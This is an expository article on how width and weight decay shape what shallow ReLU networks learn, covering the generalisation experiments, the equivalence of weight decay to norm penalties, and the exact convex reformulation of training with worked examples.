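# How width and weight decay determine what a shallow ReLU network learns, and why it generalises

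## Why do wider networks not simply overfit?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, and training is the search for numbers that make the function fit a set of examples. The shallow ReLU network is about the simplest kind that can still fit almost any data. It has a single hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive the neuron passes it on, and if not it passes on zero (this rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, each with its own multiplier:

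f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j)

Here x is a list of d input numbers, w_j holds the d input weights of neuron j, b_j is its bias (a constant), a_j is its output weight, and m is the width of the network. Each extra neuron adds d + 2 parameters, so in a wide network the parameters can easily outnumber the n training examples many times over. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly.

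Training needs a score to minimise. The standard one for this subject is half the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on the weights:

½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/2) Σ_j (‖w_j‖² + a_j²)

The first sum is the training loss, where y_i is the correct answer for example i. The second is weight decay, and λ sets its strength. Plain gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight in the direction that lowers the score. With steps of size η, the penalty multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, in addition to the change from the training loss, which is why it is called weight decay. (This does not hold for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately.) The penalty above leaves out the biases. Some papers use no biases, and others treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, in which case the penalty includes them. This choice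 can change which function has the lowest score.

The goal of training is a low test error, which is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training set. A network overfits when it matches the training set closely but does badly on new data because it has fitted chance features of the sample. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the example of a dog that sits only when it hears its owner's exact voice.

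### Why more parameters ought to hurt

The classical worry about width comes from a counting argument. If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its error rate on n random examples is an average of n independent trials, so it will probably be close to the true error rate. But training uses the data to pick a function from a huge class, so a guarantee has to cover every function in the class at once. The bigger the class, the more likely it is that some function with a high true error rate has a low error rate on the examples by chance.

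Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, counts the possible networks using the fact that computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits. With p parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bp) different networks. For n training examples, the counting argument then gives, with high probability, a gap between test and training error rates of at most roughly √(bp ln 2 / (2n)). More refined measures of capacity replace this count. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it also grows with the number of parameters.

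Put this together with the fact that a very small network cannot represent a complicated target, and the textbook picture follows. As width grows, test error should first fall, because the network can express more, and then rise, because it starts to fit noise. (In some models the error falls again after a peak, the "double descent" of *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018).)

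The theorem gives an upper bound on how badly a wide network can do, and for a wide enough network the bound is so loose that it rules nothing out. It therefore does not prove that wide networks do badly. The rise in test error was only an expectation about what would happen in practice, so experiments could overturn it without contradicting any theorem.

*What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1996) provided early evidence that larger networks need not overfit. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi trained networks of 6 to 14 hidden neurons to recognise ten people from 50 photographs. The largest network had 18,210 weights, or 364 per photograph, yet it had the lowest test error. They thought this was because big networks are easier to train, while the small ones got stuck at poor solutions. If small networks did reach zero training error, they expected extra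 neurons to make generalisation worse.

### The 2014 experiments

That prediction can be tested by comparing networks that all fit the training set perfectly. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) did this in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained shallow ReLU networks with 4 to about 4,000 hidden neurons on two standard image datasets, using 50,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 40,000 from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), all shrunk to 100 pixels. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, here of 100 images. They applied no weight decay or other explicit penalty.

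Neyshabur and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, rather than squared error. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy a little further, so no minimum exists. They therefore changed the loss to be exactly zero for answers that were correct by a wide enough margin. With this change a network can reach a global minimum, and they ran training until it did.

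On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size, and it did not rise again even when the weights outnumbered the training images, whereas the textbook account predicts that it should start rising at about 32 neurons. With 100 inputs, ten outputs and no biases, each neuron has 110 weights, so 32 neurons have 3,520 and 4,000 neurons have 440,000, about nine for every training image. For 32-bit weights, the counting bound allows a gap between test and training error rates of 0.88 at 32 neurons and nearly 10 at 4,000, although no error rate can exceed 1.

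Wider networks might do better on test data only because they can better represent the true rule for classifying the images, and this gain might hide the damage from overfitting. To remove this possible advantage, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network (4 neurons for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the data, including the test images, and then changed every label to match its output. A network of that size could now represent the rule exactly, so a wider one had no advantage in expressing it. They then trained networks of different widths on only 2,000 of the relabelled images, so that any network with 19 or more neurons had more weights than training images. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero.

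Next they tried to provoke overfitting by giving random labels to 5 percent of the relabelled data. To reach zero training error on such data, a network must fit the wrong labels too, and a wide network has plenty of spare capacity to do so. They found no significant overfitting and the same downward trend. However, 5 percent is a low level of noise, so the result doesn't give much confidence about higher levels.

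In the last variant, Neyshabur and colleagues added weight decay. Using 2,000 images with their original labels, they chose the decay strength that did best on a separate validation set. Test error fell slightly, but its trend with width did not change.

The basic finding has held up. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks with 8 to 32,768 neurons, again without weight decay. On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, 128 neurons were enough to reach zero training error, but much wider networks still did better on new images. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that variance, meaning how much the learned function changes from one training run to another, fell as width increased, the opposite of what textbooks predict.

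### The matrix factorisation analogy

Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the size of a network's weights, rather than their number, limits what it learns. They argued for this using a simpler model whose mathematics was already well understood.

Remove the ReLU, so that each neuron just passes on its weighted sum. The network now multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, which amounts to multiplying by a single matrix W = VUᵀ, where U holds the input weights and V the output weights. Limiting the number of neurons limits the rank of W, roughly the number of independent directions in which it acts. Penalising the squared weights does something different. Many pairs U, V give the same W, and the cheapest pair costs

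min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) = the trace norm of W,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and the trace norm is the sum of the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions.

A matrix can be simpler than another by rank but more complex by trace norm. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has rank 1 and trace norm 10, while a matrix with ten nonzero singular values of 0.5 has rank 10 and trace norm 5. The first is simpler by neuron count, but its weight decay penalty is twice as large.

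In matrix problems, limiting the trace norm works better than limiting the rank. Fitting data under a rank limit is computationally hard for most losses, and a search that improves U and V step by step can get stuck in many poor local minima. The trace norm is convex, and with it the same search reaches the global minimum if the inner dimension (the width) is large enough. A low trace norm also guarantees good predictions on new data, whatever the rank. Width therefore plays no part in controlling overfitting in this setting. A finite width is a computational convenience that approximates an infinitely wide model with a limited norm, and increasing the width only improves the approximation.

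By this analogy, wide ReLU networks do not overfit because their weights stay small in total, and they improve with width because more neurons allow a fit with smaller total weight. Neyshabur and colleagues also proved that weight decay on a ReLU network is equivalent to a penalty on a sum of absolute values, so the link to norms is exact when the network is trained with weight decay.

Neyshabur and colleagues used no weight decay in most of their 2014 runs, and this is the main limit on what the experiment can show. With λ = 0, nothing in the objective favours small weights, so they had to suppose that the optimiser favours them by itself. They wrote that they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was, and guessed "perhaps norm". The one comparison with explicit weight decay found a small effect, on small samples. The results are therefore strong evidence that the number of weights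 is not what limits capacity, but only weak evidence about what does limit it.

Later work suggests the guess was partly right. In the 2018 experiments, the overall size of the hidden-layer weights eventually grew with width, contrary to the theory, because wider networks have more random starting weights. But the distance that training moved the weights from their starting values did shrink. For networks with one input, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves a bound of the kind the analogy calls for, and width does not appear in it. The gap between training and test loss vanishes as n grows, provided the outputs stay bounded and the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n. The effect of explicit weight decay is also not always slight. On modular addition (adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder), *Provable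 Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports that wide ReLU networks predict better as weight decay rises through a moderate range, and worse when it is excessive.

### The best solution and the solution that training finds

People often confuse the question of which weights minimise the objective with the question of which weights a given algorithm reaches from a given start after a given number of steps. The answer to the first does not depend on how the objective is minimised. When λ = 0 and the network is wide, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and their predictions on new inputs can differ greatly. All of these settings minimise the objective, so the one that training reaches depends on the algorithm.

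Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared networks trained by SGD with networks whose weights were drawn at random, keeping only the random draws that classified every training image correctly. This is feasible only for tiny tasks, such as telling 0 from 7 after 16 examples. On that task, using small convolutional networks, the random networks classified 82.8 percent of new images correctly and the SGD-trained ones 96.3 percent. Widening the networks improved the trained ones and left the accuracy of the random ones about the same, and this pattern also held for fully connected networks. So in these tests the benefit of width came through training. But the random networks did not get worse with width either, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 remark that most global minima of a large network "would horribly overfit".

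When λ is above zero and two networks fit the data equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower objective. Training may still not find the network that minimises the objective. Because each a_j multiplies its w_j, the objective is not convex in the weights, and a step-by-step search is not guaranteed in general to reach the global minimum.

Different optimizers can produce different networks from the same penalised objective. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, studied the objective above for a network without biases whose output is divided by a number α. A larger α means the weights must be larger to fit the data, and past some point the penalty on them exceeds the reduction in error. They proved that if λ times α grows as a power of the width, then in a wide enough network the only global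 minimum has every weight at zero. They then trained networks of 128 neurons on a yacht hydrodynamics dataset for a million passes through the data, with the penalty included in the loss. Under strong decay, SGD drove the weights to zero, as the theorem predicts for the minimum, but Adam did not.

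## What does weight decay penalise in a ReLU network?

Weight decay acts like a penalty on absolute values in a ReLU network because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and any minimum of the objective is a setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among them.

### Rescaling a neuron

For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z). A neuron therefore adds the same amount to the network's output if its input weights and bias grow by a factor c while its output weight shrinks by that factor:

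(a/c) max(0, c w·x + c b) = a max(0, w·x + b)

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it stays the same, but the penalty changes. Write ‖w‖ for the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and leave the biases out of the penalty for now. After rescaling, half the neuron's sum of squares is

½(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²)

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product. The product of c²‖w‖² and a²/c² is a²‖w‖², so no rescaling can bring their average below |a|‖w‖. The average reaches that value when the two numbers are equal, at c = √(|a|/‖w‖).

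For a neuron with input weights of length 4 and an output weight of 1, half the sum of squares is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Halving the input weights and doubling the output weight makes both lengths 2 and reduces the half-sum to (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Repeating this makes the lengths 1 and 4, and the half-sum returns to 8.5. The product of the two lengths is 4 in all three cases.

Rescaling one neuron leaves the others alone, so for the whole network

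minimum over all rescalings of (λ/2) Σ_j (‖w_j‖² + a_j²) = λ Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖

This is how Neyshabur and colleagues proved their 2014 theorem, for networks without biases. Their version keeps every ‖w_j‖ at 1 or less and penalises λ Σ_j |a_j|. It has the same minimum value and the same best functions as the weight decay problem, at any width. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, date an early version of the result to 1998, but it did not become well known until Neyshabur and colleagues rediscovered it.

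At any minimum with λ above zero, each neuron must have ‖w_j‖ = |a_j|, since otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty. *PathProx* (2022) calls this the neural balance theorem. Training can reach this balance without finding a global minimum. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, for networks with one input and a penalty on every parameter, including biases. The training loss changes a neuron's squared output weight and its squared input length at the same rate, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Weight decay multiplies that difference by e^(−2λt) over a time t, so it halves about every 35 units of time when λ = 0.01 and stays constant when λ = 0.

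### Why absolute values switch neurons off

Let s = |a|‖w‖ be the strength of a neuron. Suppose one neuron is fitted to a single example with target 1, and its output there equals s. Under the absolute penalty, the objective is ½(1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ, or at zero if λ is 1 or more. Under a squared penalty, the objective is ½(1 − s)² + (λ/2)s², which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the absolute penalty turns the neuron off, while the squared penalty leaves it with strength 0.5. Even at λ = 10, the squared penalty leaves a strength of 0.09, and no finite λ brings it to zero, because the square of a very small strength adds almost nothing to the objective.

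The two penalties also lead to different divisions of the output between neurons. Suppose two neurons must produce a total output of 1, and each unit of strength yields 1 from the first neuron but only 0.8 from the second. The absolute penalty is lowest, at 1, when the first neuron produces all the output. It is 1.25 when the second neuron produces it all, and in between when both contribute. The sum of squares is lowest when both contribute, with strengths of about 0.61 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

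In a linear model, the squared penalty gives ridge regression and the absolute penalty gives the lasso. Weight decay is exactly ridge regression if the input weights stay fixed and only the output weights train. When both layers train, it behaves like the lasso because it penalises two factors that multiply each other. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives a minimal example, a linear model whose coefficients are products θ_i = u_i w_i. Weight decay on both u and w is equivalent to the lasso on θ. Parhi and Nowak call this effect the "secret sparsity of weight decay".

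However, the penalty does not discourage duplicate neurons. Two neurons with the same direction and strength 1 together compute the same function as one neuron with strength 2, and they incur the same penalty. A network at the minimum can therefore have many active neurons but only a few distinct directions.

### From neurons to measures

Scale every neuron so that its input weights have length 1. The network is now a list of directions with a signed amount attached to each, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute amounts. The list does not have to be finite. The amounts can be spread over the whole sphere of directions as a measure μ, which assigns a signed amount to each region of the sphere:

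f(x) = ∫ max(0, u·x) dμ(u)

For an ordinary network, μ is concentrated on m points. The total variation of μ, written |μ|, is its total mass, with negative mass counted as positive. For an ordinary network it equals Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖, provided no two neurons share a direction. The variation norm of f is the smallest total variation of any measure that represents f. Equivalently, it is the smallest Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖ with which networks of any width can represent f or come arbitrarily close to it.

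The word "smallest" matters because ReLU neurons are redundant in more ways than rescaling. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ equals max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂), which uses four neurons whose strengths sum to 4. Two neurons that point along x₁ + x₂ and its opposite also represent it, each with strength √2, for a sum of about 2.83. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, states only that a network's variation norm is at most the sum of its strengths. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, state that the two are equal whenever all the directions differ, which this example contradicts. The slip does not affect the link with weight decay, because minimising the objective selects the representation with the smallest sum anyway.

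In terms of measures, training with weight decay becomes

minimise over μ: ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ|μ|

This problem is convex, meaning that the objective at the average of any two candidates is never higher than the average of their objectives. Every local minimum is therefore a global one. The problem is convex because averaging two measures also averages their predictions, and the squared error and the total variation are both convex.

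The same argument fails for a network with a fixed number of neurons. The average of two functions that need m neurons each may need 2m. Averaging the weights instead does not average the functions. For example, swapping the first two neurons of a network leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes those two neurons identical, which generally changes the output. If the number of neurons is not fixed, the average of two candidates is always a candidate too.

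Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues introduced this view of training in *Convex Neural Networks* (2005). They imagined a network containing every possible hidden neuron, so that only the output weights had to be learned, and penalised the absolute values of those weights. Their neurons used a sign function or a smooth S-shaped curve rather than the ReLU. Neyshabur and colleagues later made the link to weight decay, showing that an ordinary ReLU network with weight decay has the same minimum as the infinite convex problem once m exceeds n (a later section covers how many neurons are actually needed).

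Bengio and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time. For ReLU neurons and squared error, let r_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the current error on example i. Giving a new neuron with direction u a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss at the rate |Σ_i r_i max(0, u·x_i)| and raises the penalty at the rate λ. The algorithm stops when the first rate is no more than λ for every direction, because no new neuron can then reduce the loss plus the penalty. If the existing output weights are also optimal, the network is at the global minimum. With a squared penalty on the output weights, the penalty would initially rise at rate zero, so the algorithm would add any neuron even slightly correlated with the errors.

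The problem is convex but can still be hard to solve, because each step requires finding the best direction out of infinitely many. For sign neurons, Bengio and colleagues note that this search is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows, but takes only about n³ operations with two inputs. Bach found the search hard for ReLU neurons too. He looked for convex approximations that would give a provably fast algorithm with good guarantees, but did not find any. (The next section describes a finite convex programme that avoids searching over all directions.) The equivalence is only between minima, so gradient descent on an ordinary network still faces a non-convex problem.

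Bach also studied a penalty that squares the density of the measure μ instead of taking its absolute value. Let p(u) be that density relative to a uniform spread over all directions. The variation norm uses the average of |p|, and the squared version uses the average of p². If μ spreads a total of 1 evenly over a fraction ε of the directions, then p is 1/ε there and zero elsewhere. The average of |p| is 1 however small ε is, but the average of p² is 1/ε, which grows without limit as μ concentrates on a single neuron. A single neuron therefore has a small penalty under the variation norm but, in general, an infinite one under the squared version. The squared version is a kernel method, meaning a linear method with fixed features. Training a very wide network with weight decay gives the same method if the input weights stay at random values and only the output weights are trained.

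### Penalised biases and free biases

When a neuron is rescaled, its bias must be rescaled along with its input weights. The argument works whether or not the penalty includes the bias, but the resulting norm differs. If the penalty excludes biases, each neuron contributes |a|‖w‖ to the norm. If it includes them, b counts as one more input weight, and each neuron contributes |a|√(‖w‖² + b²).

With a single input, the neuron max(0, x) has a penalty of 1 whether or not biases are penalised. The neuron max(0, x − 10) has the same shape but switches on at 10 instead of 0. Its penalty is still 1 if biases are not penalised, but √101, or about 10.05, if they are. Penalising biases therefore raises the penalty for bending the function far from the origin, so a function's penalty depends on where the origin is. It also depends on the units of the inputs. Bach handles this by setting the extra input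 that carries the bias to R, an upper bound on the size of the inputs, instead of 1, so that a bias b counts as b/R.

If biases are not penalised, a neuron with zero input weights, a large bias and a small output weight can produce a nonzero constant with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Nonzero constants therefore have a variation norm of zero, so the variation norm is strictly a seminorm, and *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) uses that term. If biases are penalised, the constant function 1 has norm 1.

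Theorists differ on whether to penalise the biases. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) leaves them unpenalised, and states that penalising them would substantially change its definitions and results. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) penalise them in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. They prove for networks with one input that the choice, which they say is commonly expected to matter little, affects whether the best-fitting function is unique and how many bends it has. They also argue that penalising the biases models practice better even when the explicit penalty omits them, because gradient steps treat biases and weights alike, so an optimiser's tendency towards small parameters should cover both. This is plausible, but it assumes that the optimiser has such a tendency.

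### Several outputs

A network that sorts images into ten categories has ten outputs, and each neuron has a vector v_j of output weights, with one entry per output. The rescaling argument carries over with ‖v_j‖ in place of |a_j|. After scaling the input weights to length 1, the penalty is

λ Σ_j ‖v_j‖

Statisticians call this the group lasso. Because the lengths are not squared, the penalty can bring a neuron's whole output vector to zero. If the vector stays nonzero, the penalty behaves more like a sum of squares across its weights and does not tend to concentrate the weight on one output.

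The penalty is therefore smaller when outputs share neurons. Suppose two outputs use the same feature, one with weight 3 and the other with weight 4. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 with two separate neurons and √(9 + 16) = 5 with one shared neuron. If ten outputs each use the feature with weight 1, the penalty is 10 with separate neurons and about 3.2 with a shared one.

The features do not have to match exactly for sharing to help. Shenouda and colleagues considered two neurons that serve different outputs and have slightly different directions. Moving the first neuron's output weights onto the second reduces the penalty by a fixed amount, which is 2λ in the example with weights 3 and 4. The move also changes the predictions, but this change shrinks to zero as the directions get closer. Sharing therefore always lowers the objective when the two directions are within a distance that depends on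 λ and the data. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) applies the same kind of group penalty to a continuous family of functions that all use the same neurons.

Sharing also lets an extra output change what the network learns for the existing ones. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) finds that the solutions can differ greatly from those of separately trained networks, even if the tasks are unrelated.

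Shenouda and colleagues tested the effect on 50 random points with two inputs and three outputs, using labels from a random network of five neurons. They trained networks of 150 neurons for two million steps with Adam. With weight decay, 5 neurons were still active at the end, and all three outputs used them. With no penalty, 130 were active. With a penalty on the absolute value of each weight, 85 were active, with little sharing between outputs. The 85 is surprising because rescaling turns this penalty into a sum of square roots of strengths, which should favour a few strong neurons even more than weight decay does. Adam may have failed to find the minimum. The experiment used only one small dataset, which was easy for weight decay because five neurons could fit it exactly.

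They also tried the group lasso on larger networks already trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. They kept the features of the last hidden layer fixed and solved for new output weights. In VGG-19, a deep image classifier, the layer shrank from 512 neurons to 99, while the sum of squared weights in the network fell by only 0.2 percent and accuracy hardly changed. In AlexNet, an older classifier, the layer shrank from 4,096 neurons to 555. Test accuracy again hardly changed, but the sum of squared weights fell by 16 percent and the training loss also fell slightly. Both could not have fallen if AlexNet's original training had reached a global minimum.

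## How can training be rewritten exactly as a convex problem?

The convex problem over measures has infinitely many unknowns, one for each direction in which a neuron can point. But the training loss depends only on the neurons' outputs at the n training examples, and the directions fall into finitely many groups according to which of those examples activate the neuron. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, used these groups to rewrite training with weight decay as a convex programme with finitely many unknowns. If the network is wide enough, the programme has exactly the same minimum value as the original objective, and its solution gives the weights of a network that attains that minimum.

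### Activation patterns

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and leave out biases for now. A neuron with input weights u is on for the examples where x_i·u is positive and off for those where it is negative. (At exactly zero the output is zero either way.) The record of which examples switch the neuron on is its activation pattern. Write the pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each example that switches the neuron on and a 0 for each of the others. The neuron's outputs on the training set are then

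max(0, Xu) = DXu

For a fixed D, this is linear in u. The ReLU is nonlinear only because D changes when u crosses from one pattern into another.

The weight vectors that belong to a pattern D are those that satisfy

(2D − I)Xu ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. This requires x_i·u ≥ 0 for every example that is on and x_i·u ≤ 0 for every example that is off. The vectors that meet these conditions form a cone: adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another vector in the set.

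There are 2^n conceivable patterns for n examples, but many may never occur. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) gives an example with the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The first two point in the same direction, so a neuron without a bias is either on for both or off for both. This leaves only four of the eight patterns: all three on, only the first two on, only the third on, and none on. With biases, all eight patterns become possible. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −5 is off for the first input, where the ReLU receives −1, and on for the second, where it receives 1.

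### The programme and its solution

Number the possible patterns from 1 to P. The programme has two weight vectors for each pattern, v_i⁺ for neurons with a positive output weight and v_i⁻ for neurons with a negative one:

minimise ½ ‖Σ_i D_i X(v_i⁺ − v_i⁻) − y‖² + λ Σ_i (‖v_i⁺‖ + ‖v_i⁻‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i⁺ ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xv_i⁻ ≥ 0 for every i

Here y is the vector of targets, and both sums run over all P patterns. The constraints keep each weight vector in the cone where its pattern holds. Without them, D_i X v_i⁺ might not be the output of a ReLU neuron.

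The programme is convex because the predictions are linear in the unknowns, the squared error and the lengths of the weight vectors are convex, and the constraints are linear inequalities. Its penalty is a group lasso in which each weight vector forms one group. Pilanci and Ergen describe the result as a sparse mixture of linear models, each applying only to the examples in its own pattern.

Each nonzero vector in the solution becomes one neuron. A vector v_i⁺ gives a neuron with input weights v_i⁺/√‖v_i⁺‖ and output weight √‖v_i⁺‖. The formula for v_i⁻ is the same, but with a negative output weight. The neuron's input and output weights then both have norm √‖v‖, as the neural balance theorem requires, and half the sum of their squared norms is ‖v‖. The network therefore has the same training predictions and the same penalty as the solution of the programme.

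It remains to show that no network can do better. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show this without duality theory. We start with any network and rescale its neurons until they are balanced. We then replace each neuron with the single vector |a_j|w_j and assign it to the matching pattern and output sign. If two neurons share both, we add their vectors. The sum stays in the cone, and the predictions do not change because they are linear there. The penalty does not rise, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. So for every network, at any width, the programme has a candidate that is at least as good.

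The minimum of the programme is therefore a lower bound on the objective of every network. A network can attain this minimum if it has at least one neuron for each nonzero vector in some solution. The smallest number of nonzero vectors in any solution is the critical width m*, which is at most n + 1 (the next section covers how it depends on the data). For m below m*, the programme gives only the lower bound.

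The equivalence also holds for any other convex loss, and for networks with penalised biases if we add a column of ones to X. It concerns only the global minimum on a given training set, so by itself it implies nothing about test error.

### The dual problem

A convex programme has a companion, called its dual, that gives lower bounds on its minimum. In this case the unknown in the dual is a vector ρ with one number for each training example. Define the correlation of a unit-length direction u with ρ as

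Σ_i ρ_i max(0, x_i·u)

and suppose that this lies between −λ and λ for every u. Now take any network whose neurons have unit-length directions u_j and signed strengths s_j, and let f be its vector of training predictions. Two inequalities hold:

½‖y − f‖² ≥ ρ·(y − f) − ½‖ρ‖²

λ Σ_j |s_j| ≥ ρ·f

The first is true because the left side minus the right side is ½‖y − f − ρ‖², which cannot be negative. The second is true because ρ·f is the sum of each s_j times the correlation of its neuron, and no correlation is larger than λ in size. Adding the two gives

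objective ≥ ρ·y − ½‖ρ‖²

Every ρ that meets the constraint thus gives a lower bound on the training objective for all networks. The dual problem is to find the ρ that gives the highest bound. The bound, ρ·y − ½‖ρ‖², equals ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − ρ‖², so the best ρ is the vector closest to y that meets the constraint. Pilanci and Ergen proved that the highest bound equals the minimum of the training objective whenever m is at least m*.

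At the optimum, both inequalities must therefore hold with equality. Equality in the first gives ρ = y − f, so the best dual vector is the list of the optimal network's errors on the training examples. Equality in the second requires every neuron with nonzero strength to have a correlation of exactly λ, or −λ if its output weight is negative. This agrees with the algorithm of Bengio and colleagues, which stops adding neurons when no direction has a correlation above λ.

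If λ is positive and the optimal network uses any neurons, its errors therefore cannot all be zero. Weight decay stops the fit when the remaining errors line up so weakly with every neuron's output that adding weight would increase the penalty by at least as much as it reduces the loss.

Pilanci and Ergen originally derived the convex programme from this dual, which has only n unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each direction u. They grouped the directions by activation pattern, so that each group forms a cone. Within a cone the correlation is linear in u, so finding its largest value is a small convex problem. Taking the dual of that problem replaces the cone's infinitely many constraints with one for each sign, which leaves 2P constraints across the P patterns. The dual of this finite problem is the programme above, with one weight vector for each constraint.

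### A complete example with two training points

Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, with targets 2 and 1, no biases, and λ = 0.5. A neuron with a positive input weight is on only for the first example (pattern 1), and a neuron with a negative input weight is on only for the second (pattern 2). Each input is a single number, so each weight vector is too. The constraints require v₁⁺ and v₁⁻ to be at least zero, and v₂⁺ and v₂⁻ to be at most zero.

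The prediction is v₁⁺ − v₁⁻ for the first example and v₂⁻ − v₂⁺ for the second. Both targets are positive, so nonzero values of v₁⁻ or v₂⁻ would only push a prediction the wrong way and add to the penalty. Both are therefore zero. Writing s for v₁⁺ and t for −v₂⁺, the objective becomes

½(s − 2)² + 0.5s + ½(t − 1)² + 0.5t

Setting the slopes to zero gives s = 1.5 and t = 0.5. The predictions are then 1.5 and 0.5, below the targets of 2 and 1. The squared errors contribute 0.25 to the objective and the penalty contributes 1, for a total of 1.25.

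The solution has v₁⁺ = 1.5 and v₂⁺ = −0.5, so the network has one neuron on each side of zero. The first has input and output weights of √1.5, about 1.22. The second has an input weight of −√0.5, about −0.71, and an output weight of 0.71. Together they compute

f(x) = 1.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

The dual problem gives the same answer. The only two unit-length directions are 1 and −1, and their correlations with ρ are ρ₁ and ρ₂. The constraint keeps both between −0.5 and 0.5, so the point (ρ₁, ρ₂) lies in a square. The point of this square closest to the targets (2, 1) is its corner (0.5, 0.5). These coordinates are the network's two errors, and both neurons reach the limit of 0.5. The lower bound is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 1.25, which equals the objective.

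As λ grows, both predictions fall by the same amount until one reaches zero. At λ = 1 they are 1 and 0, so only the first neuron remains, and at λ = 2 the whole network is zero. Eshima and Yamada proved a formula of this kind for any number of examples with one input and no biases. On each side of zero, the slope of the optimal function is the sum of the products x_i y_i, moved towards zero by λ (stopping at zero), then divided by the sum of x_i².

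The example also shows why the width condition matters. With λ = 0.5, a one-neuron network reaches its lowest objective, 1.375, by fitting the first example. The programme's value of 1.25 is then a lower bound that the network cannot reach.

Pilanci and Ergen point out that the dual can bound how far any given network is from the optimum. Suppose training has produced the one-neuron solution in a network with room for two neurons. Its errors are 0.5 and 1. The direction −1 has a correlation of 1 with these errors, which is above λ, so the network is not optimal. Halving both errors gives a vector that satisfies the dual constraint and gives a lower bound of about 0.84 on the minimum. The minimum therefore lies between about 0.84 and 1.375, and we can find this range without solving the programme.

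### The number of patterns and the cost of an exact solution

For each training example, a flat boundary through the origin separates the weight vectors that switch a neuron on from those that leave it off. The patterns are the regions between these n boundaries. Let r be the rank of X, the number of independent directions that the inputs span. Then the number of patterns satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σ_{k=0}^{r−1} C(n−1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n−1)/r)^r

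where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1, and e is about 2.718. For 100 examples, the simpler bound on the right gives about 72,000 patterns at r = 2 and about 4 × 10^15 at r = 10.

The sum in the middle is much tighter, and it is exact when the inputs have no special alignment. It gives 200 patterns at r = 2 and about 3.8 × 10^12 at r = 10. The 200 arises because, with two input features, each example's boundary is a line through the origin that crosses the circle of directions twice, so 100 lines cut the circle into 200 arcs.

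The programme does not grow with the width because these are the patterns of a single neuron. With 200 patterns per neuron, a search over the joint patterns of ten neurons would have to consider about 10^23 combinations. The programme needs only 400 weight vectors, because it includes every pattern once for each sign and the penalty selects among them.

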